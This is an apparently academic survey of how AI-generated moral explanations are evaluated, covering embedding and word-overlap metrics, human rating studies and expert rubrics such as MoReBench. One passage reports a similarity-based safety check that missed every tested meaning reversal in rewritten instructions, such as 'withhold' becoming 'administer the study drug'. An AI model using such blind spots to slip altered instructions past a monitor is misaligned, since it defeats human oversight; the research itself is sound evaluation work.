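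Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale, so researchers often rescale them. If $F$ is the raw score and $b$ is the average score for unrelated sentences, the rescaled score is $(F-b)/(1-b)$. With $b = 0.83$, a raw score of 0.88 becomes 0.29. A BERTScore of 0.29 in one paper may therefore mean the same as 0.88 in another.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it correlated with human judgments better than existing metrics did. This result may not carry over to moral explanations, because someone explaining a moral judgment chooses which reasons to give, while a translator has to reproduce a given meaning.

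A simpler embedding score computes one vector for each whole text and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Search engines and AI agents widely use this score, which is why much of the recent evidence on negation concerns it.

### Do embedding scores notice a reversal?

Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tested two kinds of embedding score. BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings from a candidate and a reference, and all-mpnet-base-v2 produces whole-sentence vectors. They used DEMETR, a benchmark that alters translations in specific ways and measures how far a metric's score falls. They also retrained a small BLEURT model and all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 30,000 sentences, each paired with a negated version and a paraphrase. The figures below show how strongly each metric reacted to four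 changes.

| Metric | Unrelated text | Negation | Antonym | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| NegBLEURT (retrained) | 1.64 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| NegMPNet (retrained) | 1.03 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

In the benchmark's original tests, BERTScore had the highest sensitivity to negation and antonyms, at only 0.21 and 0.15. Retraining helped a lot, so low sensitivity isn't inherent to embeddings. However, the score from the retrained metric, NegBLEURT, changes almost as much for a spelling mistake as for an antonym, and it hardly changes when the words of a sentence are shuffled. For moral text, the weaker result on antonyms matters more than the strong one on negation, because writers reverse verdicts with "fine" or "acceptable" at least as easily as with "not".

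Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that many tests of this kind confuse reversals with restatements, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In his texts, natural reversals had an index of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful rewrites about 0.06. The reference about promises fits this pattern closely, with an index of 0.78 for the "fine" version and 0.06 for the one about keeping your word.

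He then tested nine encoder configurations (an encoder is a model that turns text into vectors) on two tasks. He measured AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen reversal, where 0.5 is chance. When reversals were close in wording and faithful texts were distant, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every faithful text. When he balanced word overlap, AUROC for the same encoders ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The best two reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with equally high overlap.

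So good encoders represent the difference, but differences in wording obscure it. An evaluator of moral explanations can't balance the overlap in wording, because nothing constrains how models and annotators phrase their texts. Frias also audited a working safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It caught none of 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine of 0.96. The check did even worse at detecting changes from "must" to "should", which in ethics is the difference between a duty and a recommendation. These are small tests by a single author, with ten pairs per condition, but they point in the same direction as the older results.

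*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with sentences that had only slight disturbances. One encoder separated the two well, but another placed the negated sentences closer to the original than it placed the disturbed ones. Negation became harder to detect as sentences grew longer, so scores that rely on encoders may miss it more often in rationales than in rules of thumb, which are usually shorter.

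A model trained to detect contradictions can replace a similarity score, but it may work on its developer's own examples and fail on someone else's. In Frias's test, such a model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of texts but 0.53, barely above chance, on another set written separately.

### Tests on moral text

Reversals are a worst case, and most generated explanations don't contradict their references. In practice, it matters more how well these scores correlate with human ratings of ordinary output.

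*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, each with a moral. The researchers had three models write their own morals for the stories, then computed each one's BERTScore against the original moral. Annotators also rated the model-written morals from 1 (unrelated to the story's message) to 5 (captures it perfectly).

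| Model | Average human rating | Average BERTScore | Correlation within the model's morals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.83 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Both measures rank the three models in the same order, but this is weak evidence at the system level. Neighboring models are 0.07 and 0.10 points apart, while each model's ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.3. At the item level, a correlation of 0.28 to 0.35 means BERTScore accounts for 8–12% of the variation in ratings. Newer models have long since replaced all three, and there is no evidence that the metric works better on their output.

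Automatic scores and human ratings disagree on the morals written for one fable, in which a rooster wins a fight, crows about it from a rooftop and is carried off by an eagle. The original moral is "Pride goes before destruction". Compared with it, Llama's "Pride goes before a fall" has a ROUGE-1 of 0.67, while Claude's "The proud are often brought low" scores zero. All the generated morals for this fable are correct and have similar BERTScores, but annotators preferred fuller versions like Claude's. Marcuzzo and colleagues suspect that the annotators compared the morals with each other, despite instructions to rate each one separately. If so, some of the disagreement may be due to how the annotators rated the morals.

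The references also have problems. Aesop gave no moral for "The Wolf and the Raven", and the familiar one comes from Roger L'Estrange's 1692 translation. The researchers replaced some original morals because they reflected outdated values. A model that wrote a better moral than L'Estrange's would lose points for differing from the reference.

Results are less clear for longer answers. In *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions*, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022) built AiSocrates, a system based on a language model that is now obsolete. It answered 130 questions from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which philosophers respond to readers' dilemmas. Annotators compared each answer with the published one, without knowing which was which, and marked which of the two offered multiple perspectives, was coherent and gave sound reasoning. For each metric, the researchers then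 checked how often these criteria were met by answers scoring at least half a standard deviation above average, and by those scoring at least half a standard deviation below.

| Metric | Group | Multiple perspectives | Coherent | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Low | 51% | 41% | 62% |
| | High | 70% | 53% | 72% |
| ROUGE-2 | Low | 63% | 46% | 69% |
| | High | 68% | 50% | 71% |
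| BLEU | Low | 62% | 51% | 74% |
| | High | 56% | 44% | 68% |

(ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words.) Bang and colleagues report that the BERTScore difference for multiple perspectives is statistically significant, with p < 0.05. The percentages correspond to 30 of 43 answers against 19 of 37, which gives

$$z = \frac{0.698 - 0.514}{\sqrt{0.6125 \times 0.3875 \times \left(\frac{1}{43}+\frac{1}{37}\right)}} \approx 1.69$$

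This difference gives p ≈ 0.046 in a one-sided test and p ≈ 0.092 in the usual two-sided test. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.07 even when one-sided. The difference is also the largest of nine, and one this large is not surprising among nine comparisons. BLEU's differences were in the wrong direction on all three criteria, but chance could easily explain those too (for example, 14 of 25 against 24 of 39 for multiple perspectives). The study's results are equally compatible with a modest advantage for BERTScore and no advantage.

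Annotators also found that only about 67% of the philosophers' own answers offered multiple perspectives. An answer could closely resemble a reference from the other third and, like that reference, offer only one perspective.

*e-ViL* (2021), a much larger study of non-moral explanations, found similar figures. It collected human ratings for 3,566 explanations that four models had written for their answers to questions about images. Across all the data, BERTScore had the highest Spearman correlation with the ratings, at 0.293, while BLEU and ROUGE-L scored between 0.21 and 0.24. The correlations varied widely between datasets. On simple questions, such as what sport a person in a photo is doing, the word-based metric METEOR reached 0.44. On questions about film scenes that called for guesses about motives, no metric exceeded 0.14, and BLEU and ROUGE-L had no significant correlation. The paper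 suggests that complex or speculative explanations can take more forms. Moral rationales are probably more like the explanations of film scenes than those of sports photos.

Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, measured how similar people's explanations were to each other. Annotators read Reddit posts about COVID-19, rated aspects such as how far the narrator blamed other people, and explained each rating. Two annotators' explanations of the same rating for the same post had a ROUGE-L of 0.253, compared with 0.261 for explanations of that rating for different posts. BLEU was also higher for the mismatched explanations (0.060 against 0.042), while BERTScore was slightly higher for the matched ones (0.357 against 0.336). The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the mismatched figures draw on three sampled explanations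 each. Still, if word overlap doesn't distinguish explanations of the same post from explanations of different posts, it can hardly measure how well a model explains a post. Zhan and colleagues used human raters instead.

### Many valid rules, one reference

These correlations are low partly because the scores match paraphrases poorly. But even a perfect measure of meaning would give low scores to some good moral rules, because the reference is usually just one of several good answers.

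Forbes and colleagues asked each worker to write one to five rules per situation, each expressing a distinct idea, and collected an average of about 2.8 per situation. The rules average only ten words, yet about 260,000 of the 292,000 are unique. Rules count as different if their wording differs at all, but with sentences this short, the figure still shows how rarely two people write the same thing.

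One of their rules for "Punching a friend who stole from me" is "It is unacceptable to injure a person". If that rule is the reference, another of their rules, "People should not steal from others", has a ROUGE-1 score of zero because they share no words. A third, "It is bad to betray a friend", scores 0.57, entirely from "it", "is", "to" and "a". The opposite of the reference, "It is acceptable to injure a person", scores 0.86.

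A simple model shows how much a single reference costs. Suppose that four equally good rules fit each situation and the annotator happened to write one of them. Half of a model's outputs are good rules, spread evenly over the four, and half are bad. The metric is perfect at recognising the same point in any wording, so it outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A good rule then matches with probability $q = 1/4$, and a bad one never does. The correlation between the metric and the true quality is

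$$r = \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1.75}} \approx 0.38$$

This is close to the figures from MORABLES, although real metrics also make mistakes about meaning and real quality comes in degrees. It suggests that better embeddings alone won't raise the correlations much. If the annotators had written three of the four rules, $q$ would be 3/4 and the correlation would be 0.77.

It also helps explain why T5 scored only about 11 out of 100 on BLEU in Social Chemistry 101, although people rated its rules as highly relevant. The low score mostly reflects how many other rules the model could have written. Forbes and colleagues also used BERTScore to match each new situation with the most similar one in the training data, then copied a human-written rule from it. The copied rules averaged only 2.00 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 1.25 for rules picked at random, so even the closest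 known situation often needed a different rule.

Two related collections have the same problem to different degrees. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, the rules concern a chatbot's reply, and one reply can raise several moral issues at once. Each short narrative in Moral Stories combines a norm with a situation, an intention, actions and their consequences. A model asked to write an action for one of these stories is given the norm, which rules out many answers. But if the norm is to keep promises, Ana could still skip the concert, go late, or find a replacement her friend accepts, and a single reference would contain only one of these actions.

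### Several references and best match

An evaluator who has several references can keep the highest score:

$$\text{score}(\hat{y}) = \max_{j}\ s(\hat{y}, r_j)$$

When BLEU is given several references, it gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them. That is reasonable for translations, which all express the same meaning, but moral references can disagree. With "It is unacceptable to injure a person" as the only reference, "It is OK to injure a person" has a BLEU of 0.49. Adding "It is OK to want to take revenge" as a second reference raises the score to 0.80, even though neither reference supports the candidate, because the candidate joins the beginning of the second to the end of the first. Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and taking the highest score avoids this problem.

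Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *MFTCXplain*, used best-match scoring on moral rationales of a restricted kind. Their dataset contains 3,000 tweets in four languages, many of them hateful. Annotators labelled each tweet with up to three moral categories, such as harm or betrayal, and highlighted the words that justified each label. Models had to do the same. For each tweet, the best-match score takes the model's rationale, computes its Jaccard index with each human rationale, and keeps the highest. The researchers then average over tweets:

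$$\text{Jaccard}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ \text{Jaccard}(\text{Pred}_i, \text{Gold}_{ij})$$

The choice of formula changed some results substantially. On Portuguese tweets, GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting scored 0.10 on the ordinary index and 0.44 on the best match, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.30 and 0.57. Two human annotators' rationales for the same tweets had an index of 0.55 to 0.63, so Llama scores about as well as a person under the best-match formula. But this comparison favors the model if each human rationale was compared only with its counterpart, rather than with the best match among several. On Persian tweets, Llama's score fell from 0.31 to 0.27, perhaps because its highlights overlapped a little with each human rationale but didn't closely match any of them.

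Taking the best match also ignores coverage, so a model that mentions only harm can get full marks on a tweet where annotators found both harm and betrayal. Trager and colleagues therefore also report a bidirectional score, which averages the overlap from the model's words to the annotators' and from the annotators' words to the model's. A model loses points on this score if it highlights everything or misses a rationale.

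Word overlap is a fairer measure here than for free-text rationales, such as one for Ana's case, because the annotators and the model all choose words from the same tweet. Taking the highest score against any one reference also means that a model can get a perfect score by repeating an annotator's bad reasoning, such as a claim that promises to friends don't bind anyone.

Evaluators can deal with reversed verdicts separately. *e-ViL* gives an explanation zero if the model's answer to the question was wrong, so a model's overall score is

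$$S_O = S_T \times S_E$$

where $S_T$ is the share of correct answers (or a similar score for the task) and $S_E$ is the average quality of the explanations that accompany them. In the promise example, "it is fine" would fail on the verdict before anyone compared its wording. This works if the case has a settled verdict. Where reasonable people disagree, the same rule would give zero to every explanation on one side, however good the reasons.

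### What the scores are still good for

Oliva and colleagues conclude that word-overlap scores are most useful when a text has to stay close to its reference or is very short. A few tasks in moral evaluation fit this description. A platform that wants a model to quote the exact rule behind a moderation decision can check the quotation with ROUGE-L. A researcher who suspects that a model has memorized published answers can look for unusually high overlap with them.

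Researchers can also use similarity scores to choose texts for people to read. When Marcuzzo and colleagues wrote wrong answers for a multiple-choice version of their task, they had to make sure none was accidentally right. They used word overlap and a BERTScore above 0.4 to pick out suspicious cases, then checked those by hand. A false alarm in such a task takes only a few seconds to read, but a missed paraphrase is more serious, so they also had annotators validate the whole dataset.

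The scores are also good for detecting outright failure. In Forbes and colleagues' test, GPT-2 XL had a BLEU score of 0.46 out of 100 before any training on moral rules, and its output did not look like rules. After training, its score was 6.53. A developer can easily run such a check after every change to a model.

These scores are less useful for telling good texts apart. Oliva and colleagues cite research in which word-overlap metrics identified poor systems but struggled to separate medium from high quality, and another study in which versions of ROUGE disagreed more about summaries that people had rated highly. Moral advice from current models almost always looks like advice, so developers now mostly need to compare fluent, relevant answers that give different reasons. A reference containing a third set of reasons gives little basis for choosing between two such answers.

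## Human ratings of moral explanations

People don't need a reference text to choose between two answers that give different reasons, so researchers use human ratings to compare models and to check other scores.

### Writing criteria for raters

*NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, a long-obsolete model, to extract social rules from conversations in television shows, chats and phone calls. Ten crowdworkers per example rated the rules on five criteria, from 1 ("awful") to 5 ("excellent"). The instructions gave a good and a bad rule for each criterion, all for one scene in which someone suggests dividing a project's tasks by expertise. The table paraphrases the longer examples.

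| Criterion | What the worker judges | Good rule | Bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Did the conversation inspire the rule? | It's important to play to people's strengths | It is good to earn money and retire early |
| Well-formedness | Does it stand alone and join a judgment to an action? | It is good to play to people's strengths | Deliver the best results |
| Correctness | Do people agree that it holds? | Assigning tasks by expertise improves results | Assigning tasks by alphabetical order of last names improves results |
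| Insightfulness | Does it explain what the society accepts? | Assigning tasks by expertise also motivates people and helps them work together | It is nice to deliver good results |
| Relatableness | Does it balance vague and specific? | Assigning tasks by skill with relevant software, such as Excel, improves results | Assigning tasks by skill with Excel improves results |

Relatableness matters most for rules of thumb. For Ana's case, "It is wrong to let people down" is too vague to guide anyone, and "It is wrong to skip a friend's move for a Saturday concert" applies to almost no other case. Some of the examples are less helpful because the good rules for the last three criteria are factual claims about what makes a project succeed, so a strict worker could mark them down for well-formedness. The correctness question is also about what people agree on, so a rule that most people wrongly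 accept should get a high mark.

Average scores on the five criteria did not predict which rules workers preferred. Rules retrieved from Social Chemistry 101 averaged about 3.9 across the criteria, while those from a basic version of NORMSAGE averaged about 3.6, with only 2.8 for well-formedness. Yet workers counted the basic version's rules among the best for a conversation 51% of the time, and the retrieved rules only 6% of the time.

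### Blind comparisons with human writers

In several studies, researchers have asked people simpler questions about longer texts. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and an undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers always used GPT-4's first answer but picked the best answers from 68 students, so the selection favored the humans.

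Participants did not know that a machine had written any of the passages. For each of ten questions, such as which writer was more intelligent, they chose one passage or stated no preference. Out of ten pairs, GPT-4's median lead was three for intelligence, two for rationality and agreement, and one for trustworthiness, fairness, virtue and being a better person. Neither side had a significant lead on compassion, emotion or bias.

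Aharoni and colleagues describe the overall effect as large, with $r = 0.64$. This figure comes from dividing the test statistic by the square root of the sample size:

$$r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10.88}{\sqrt{286}} \approx 0.64$$

It therefore reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. Over all ten questions, GPT-4's median lead was only 1.4 pairs out of ten.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger human comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.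 In another study in the paper, GPT's explanations were rated slightly higher than those of ordinary participants.

GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) raise this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* and avoid it by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. When participants rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, GPT-4 and Appiah scored practically the same, differing by 0.11 points. When participants had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. These results are compatible because a forced choice registers even a slight preference.

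Raters have found models' moral explanations about as good as a well-known ethicist's since at least GPT-4, and today's models have long surpassed GPT-4.

### Knowing or guessing the author

After the ratings, Aharoni and colleagues told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair. About 80% then identified the chatbot's passage in more than half of the pairs, although only seven people had suspected a machine beforehand. If people can often recognize a chatbot's writing once they consider the possibility, their opinion of machines may influence their ratings.

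*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024) collected answers to 60 scenarios from thirty people and two GPT-3.5 models. Each answer gave a yes-or-no verdict and a justification. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to save five. New participants then guessed whether each answer came from a person or a machine, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

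The figures below come from the published version, *A moral Turing test*. They are Cohen's d values (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) for agreement with human and machine answers.

| Scenario | By actual author | By the author participants guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | 0.58 in favor of humans | 0.67 in favor of humans |
| Impersonal dilemma | 0.19, not significant | 0.31 in favor of humans |
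| Personal dilemma | 0.49 in favor of machines | 0.50 in favor of humans |

In personal dilemmas, when results for the two models were pooled, participants agreed more with the machines' answers but also agreed more with answers they thought were human. The machine's lead was significant only for the newer model, and the preference for supposedly human answers only for the older one.

The guesses can't show that a belief about the author lowers agreement, because people may guess that a machine wrote an answer when they dislike it. Garcia and colleagues consider a similar explanation. The agreement score also averages ratings of the verdict and the justification. The newer model endorsed harmful acts in personal dilemmas less often than people did, so participants may have preferred its verdicts rather than its reasons. Cost-benefit words such as "lives" and "save" predicted disagreement,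 which fits this explanation.

The surface features that affected participants' guesses, such as length and typos, did not directly predict agreement. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos, the share of correct guesses fell below 60%, but the differences in agreement did not change significantly.

In their main experiment, with 642 laypeople, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to see the source of each piece of advice and others not to. Participants chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the source and 46.8% when they did. Labeling the advice therefore lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points, from a slight majority to a slight minority. Participants who had to choose an adviser before seeing any advice chose AI only 27.4% of the time.

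Lower ratings do not necessarily make the advice less influential. In Wolff's experiments, AI-generated moral advice changed people's decisions as much as human advice did.

### Perceived quality and soundness

A rater's preference is evidence about how an explanation comes across. Aharoni and colleagues asked raters ten questions, none of which was about whether the reasons were relevant to the case or supported the verdict. Several were about the writer's character, such as which writer was "more morally virtuous". They averaged all ten answers into a single quality score because the answers were closely related, but, as with the debate posts, that relationship may only reflect a general impression of each passage.

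Asking raters more specific questions doesn't necessarily measure soundness either. Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content*, had eight models, all now obsolete, argue both that certain posts were sexist and that they were not. The dataset's annotators had labelled these posts sexist. Six evaluators judged a sample of the arguments. On average across the models, they rated 57% of the criticisms and 55% of the defences "very helpful" for understanding why people might hold that view. They also rated the two sides similarly for relevance.

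The evaluators did nothing wrong, since an argument can help a reader understand a view without giving good grounds for it. But a developer who took these ratings as a measure of soundness would conclude that the models' arguments for two opposite verdicts were equally sound. Asking raters whether they agree wouldn't solve the problem, because agreement depends on what they already believe. In Ana's case, a rater who thinks promises between friends are binding may agree with the fluent, empty rationale simply because they share its verdict.

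### Rating the steps separately

Kilov and colleagues tried to get past general impressions by asking about five steps of moral reasoning. Raters saw two answers to the same case and chose the one that better:

1. identified the morally relevant features,
2. weighed their importance,
3. connected them to reasons,
4. combined the reasons into a clear conclusion, and
5. identified what further information might matter.

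In the first experiment, 590 raters compared answers from six models and from laypeople on 12 cases from earlier research. In the second, 586 raters compared answers to 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. This time, professional philosophers also wrote answers. For both experiments, the researchers selected the best human answer to each case.

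They analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each writer a strength $\beta$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Kilov and colleagues report strengths, with laypeople at 0 by definition. The table converts the significant strengths for the first step into a model's chance of beating a layperson's answer.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
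|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Not significant |
| o1 | 56% | Not significant |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Not significant | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | Not significant | Not significant |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell the furthest, from slightly better than laypeople to clearly worse, and its results for weighing the features were almost the same. On the third step, which is the closest to what a rationale does, only GPT-4o did better than laypeople on the published cases, and no model differed significantly from them on the new ones. The reversal was therefore in noticing and weighing facts, with little sign of a change in how well the models gave reasons.

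Kilov and colleagues attribute the reversal to the irrelevant details and to the models' familiarity with published cases, but the second experiment also had new human writers, and most of its raters lived in the UK, while most in the first lived in the US and Canada. Using the same writers and raters and adding irrelevant details to only half of the cases would isolate the effect of those details.

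The raters also disagreed a lot. On average, 72% of them chose the more popular answer in the first experiment and 73% in the second. The sample sizes imply about nine to twelve raters per comparison, and if they had all flipped coins, the more popular answer would still have received 61–64% of the votes on average. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two randomly chosen raters agreed on roughly 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. This low agreement limits how accurately any automatic score can predict a single rater's choice.

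### How much people agree about reasons

People agree much more about verdicts than about the reasons for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgment tasks. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. For three of the five types of task, they also picked the reasons for their verdict from a fixed list that included harm, promise-keeping and respect. Several models did the same.

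Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Two annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%, but these similar figures don't mean the models matched human performance, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. With three annotators, 88.1% agreement between pairs means each annotator matched the majority about 94% of the time on average. This overstates their agreement, because each annotator's own vote helped to form the majority.

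Agreement on grounds was much lower. The first two rows of the table below use the Jaccard index, because annotators could pick several principles. The other two rows give the share of pairs that picked the same single option. The last column divides the mismatch between two people by the mismatch between a person and a model.

| Grounds | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model | Mismatch between people as a share of person–model mismatch |
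|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense cases | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 | 89% |
| Principles, cases about duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 | 96% |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 | 79% |
| Reasons about justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 | 78% |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can hide a systematic difference in moral grounds. This is less striking when compared with how much people differ from each other. In commonsense cases, the mismatch between a person and a model is 0.650 (1 − 0.350), which the paper attributes to a difference between humans and models. The mismatch between two people is 0.580, about nine-tenths as large. Two annotators could also agree on a verdict and give different grounds, and nobody would normally call them misaligned.

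The index overstates some of this disagreement. If one annotator picks promise-keeping for Ana's case and another picks promise-keeping and harm, they agree on the main reason, but the index is only 0.5.

Still, noise can't easily explain the remaining gap between person–model and person–person overlap. Frontier models are more consistent with each other than people are. If they used the same considerations as people, with less noise, they should overlap with a person at least as much as another person does. But person–model overlap is lower on all four measures. The gap may be smaller or larger for frontier models alone, since the person–model figures also include weaker open models. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the overlaps.

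Annotators and models differed most clearly on excuses. One item asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all such items, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38%), while frontier models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). Models also cited promise-keeping much less than people did, even though people cited it more than any other principle in cases about duties. In Ana's case, a model with this tendency might say she disrespected her friend, where most people would say she broke her word.

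It is hard to say whether this reflects different moral priorities or a different reading of the form. The models all received one set of instructions, and adding a sentence to explain that "irrelevant" takes precedence for bad excuses might close much of the gap.

### Crowds and experts

Most of these ratings came from laypeople, who may miss flaws that a specialist would notice. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, the philosophers' answers scored no higher than the laypeople's on any of the five steps. Either the philosophers did not reason better about these cases, or they did and the raters missed it. The experiment can't show which, because no philosophers rated the answers.

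A preliminary study by Meincke and colleagues compared the choices of 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 experts, mostly ethics academics and clergy. The online participants chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 59.6% of the time, the students 51.3% and the experts 55.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that experts find the two kinds of advice equally valuable. But only 11 of the experts made these choices, and the reported confidence interval corresponds to a range of 34% to 75%, so experts in general could have a clear preference for either source.

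Even a large panel would not provide a single standard, since experts disagree about ethics as they do about argument quality. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that advised doctors on medical ethics after learning from an ethicist's answers to practice cases. It needed one definitive answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it approximated the judgment of the one who had trained it.

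### What averaging hides

Researchers usually combine ratings into an average or a majority label. Suppose ten people rate a rationale that condemns Ana. Seven give it a 5. The other three think a day's notice is enough and give it a 1, so the average is 3.8. A bland rationale that gets eight 4s and two 3s also averages 3.8, although nobody strongly objects to it. A model trained on the averages would treat the two as equally good.

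Majority labels usually discard minority views. If 30% of the population holds a minority view, a panel of three randomly chosen people will have a majority for that view about 22% of the time. With eleven people, this falls to about 8%, and with a hundred it practically never happens. Hiring more raters makes a label more reliable, which researchers rightly want, but also more likely to exclude the minority view.

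Filtering has a similar effect. For one of their tests, Fung and colleagues kept a rule only if at least three annotators agreed on its correctness, which tends to remove contested rules. Giving each post a single label also makes disputed judgments look settled. In the dataset that Guo and colleagues used, three annotators failed to agree on about half of the implicitly sexist posts, and on 73% of those containing backhanded compliments.

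Researchers can avoid much of this by publishing individual ratings and comparing a model with the whole distribution. Machidon and colleagues did so for moral principles, keeping every principle that annotators had picked. This preserves only the views that someone on the panel holds, and their five annotators all had a broadly Central European background. In one item, a seller says he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. All the annotators who judged it found this reasonable and the frontier models did not, but a different panel might have agreed with the models.

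## Expert-written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes once, before seeing any answers. A model, or sometimes another person, then checks each answer against the list. A panel of raters, by contrast, has to read every new answer, and each rater applies a private standard. Experts can still disagree about which criteria belong in a rubric, but other people can read the criteria they chose.

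### How MoReBench works

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to moral reasoning. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of them with a doctorate, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas, a person needs advice. In the rest, an AI system has to decide what to do, such as whether to give students at a chess academy fewer hints because they have stopped thinking for themselves.

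In one published example, the leader of a Himalayan expedition has minutes to decide whether to push on to the summit. Turning back means losing the season's only chance to collect data that might help treat hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. But Alex, one of the climbers, shows early signs of altitude sickness. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's close friend, thinks they can go on.

The experts wrote between 20 and 49 criteria for each dilemma. Each criterion had to test one thing that a text either does or doesn't do, and the criteria together had to cover every important consideration without overlapping. The experts also sorted the criteria into five dimensions.

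| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria | Example from the climbing rubric, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Finding the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% | Weighs at least two competing values (+3) |
| Logical process | Integrating the considerations and justifying how they interact | 24.2% | Considers that sickness in the strongest climber could signal danger for the others (+3) |
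| Helpful outcome | Clarifying the options and what they lead to | 16.1% | States a clear conclusion (+3) |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% | States that the implications of each option must be considered (+2) |
| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya (−3) |

The numbers in brackets are weights. A weight of +3 means that an answer is fundamentally flawed without the feature described, and +1 means the feature is a nice extra. Negative weights are for faults, from a minor tangent (−1) to advice that makes the answer harmful (−3). More than 90% of the criteria have positive weights, most often +2.

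A second expert then reviewed each rubric. Reviewers could add criteria, change weights, split criteria that tested two things, and delete any that rested on a moral claim many philosophers reject. The research team checked the result. Each rubric therefore reflects the judgment of at least two experts. Handoko and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the benchmark that most of the experts were from Western countries.

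A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five moral theories. The theories are Kant's deontology, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and two that derive morality from agreement, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism. In Ana's case, a contractualist would ask whether her friend could reasonably reject a principle that lets people drop promises for concerts. A contractarian would ask whether self-interested people would agree to that principle, given what each gains from being able to rely on others.

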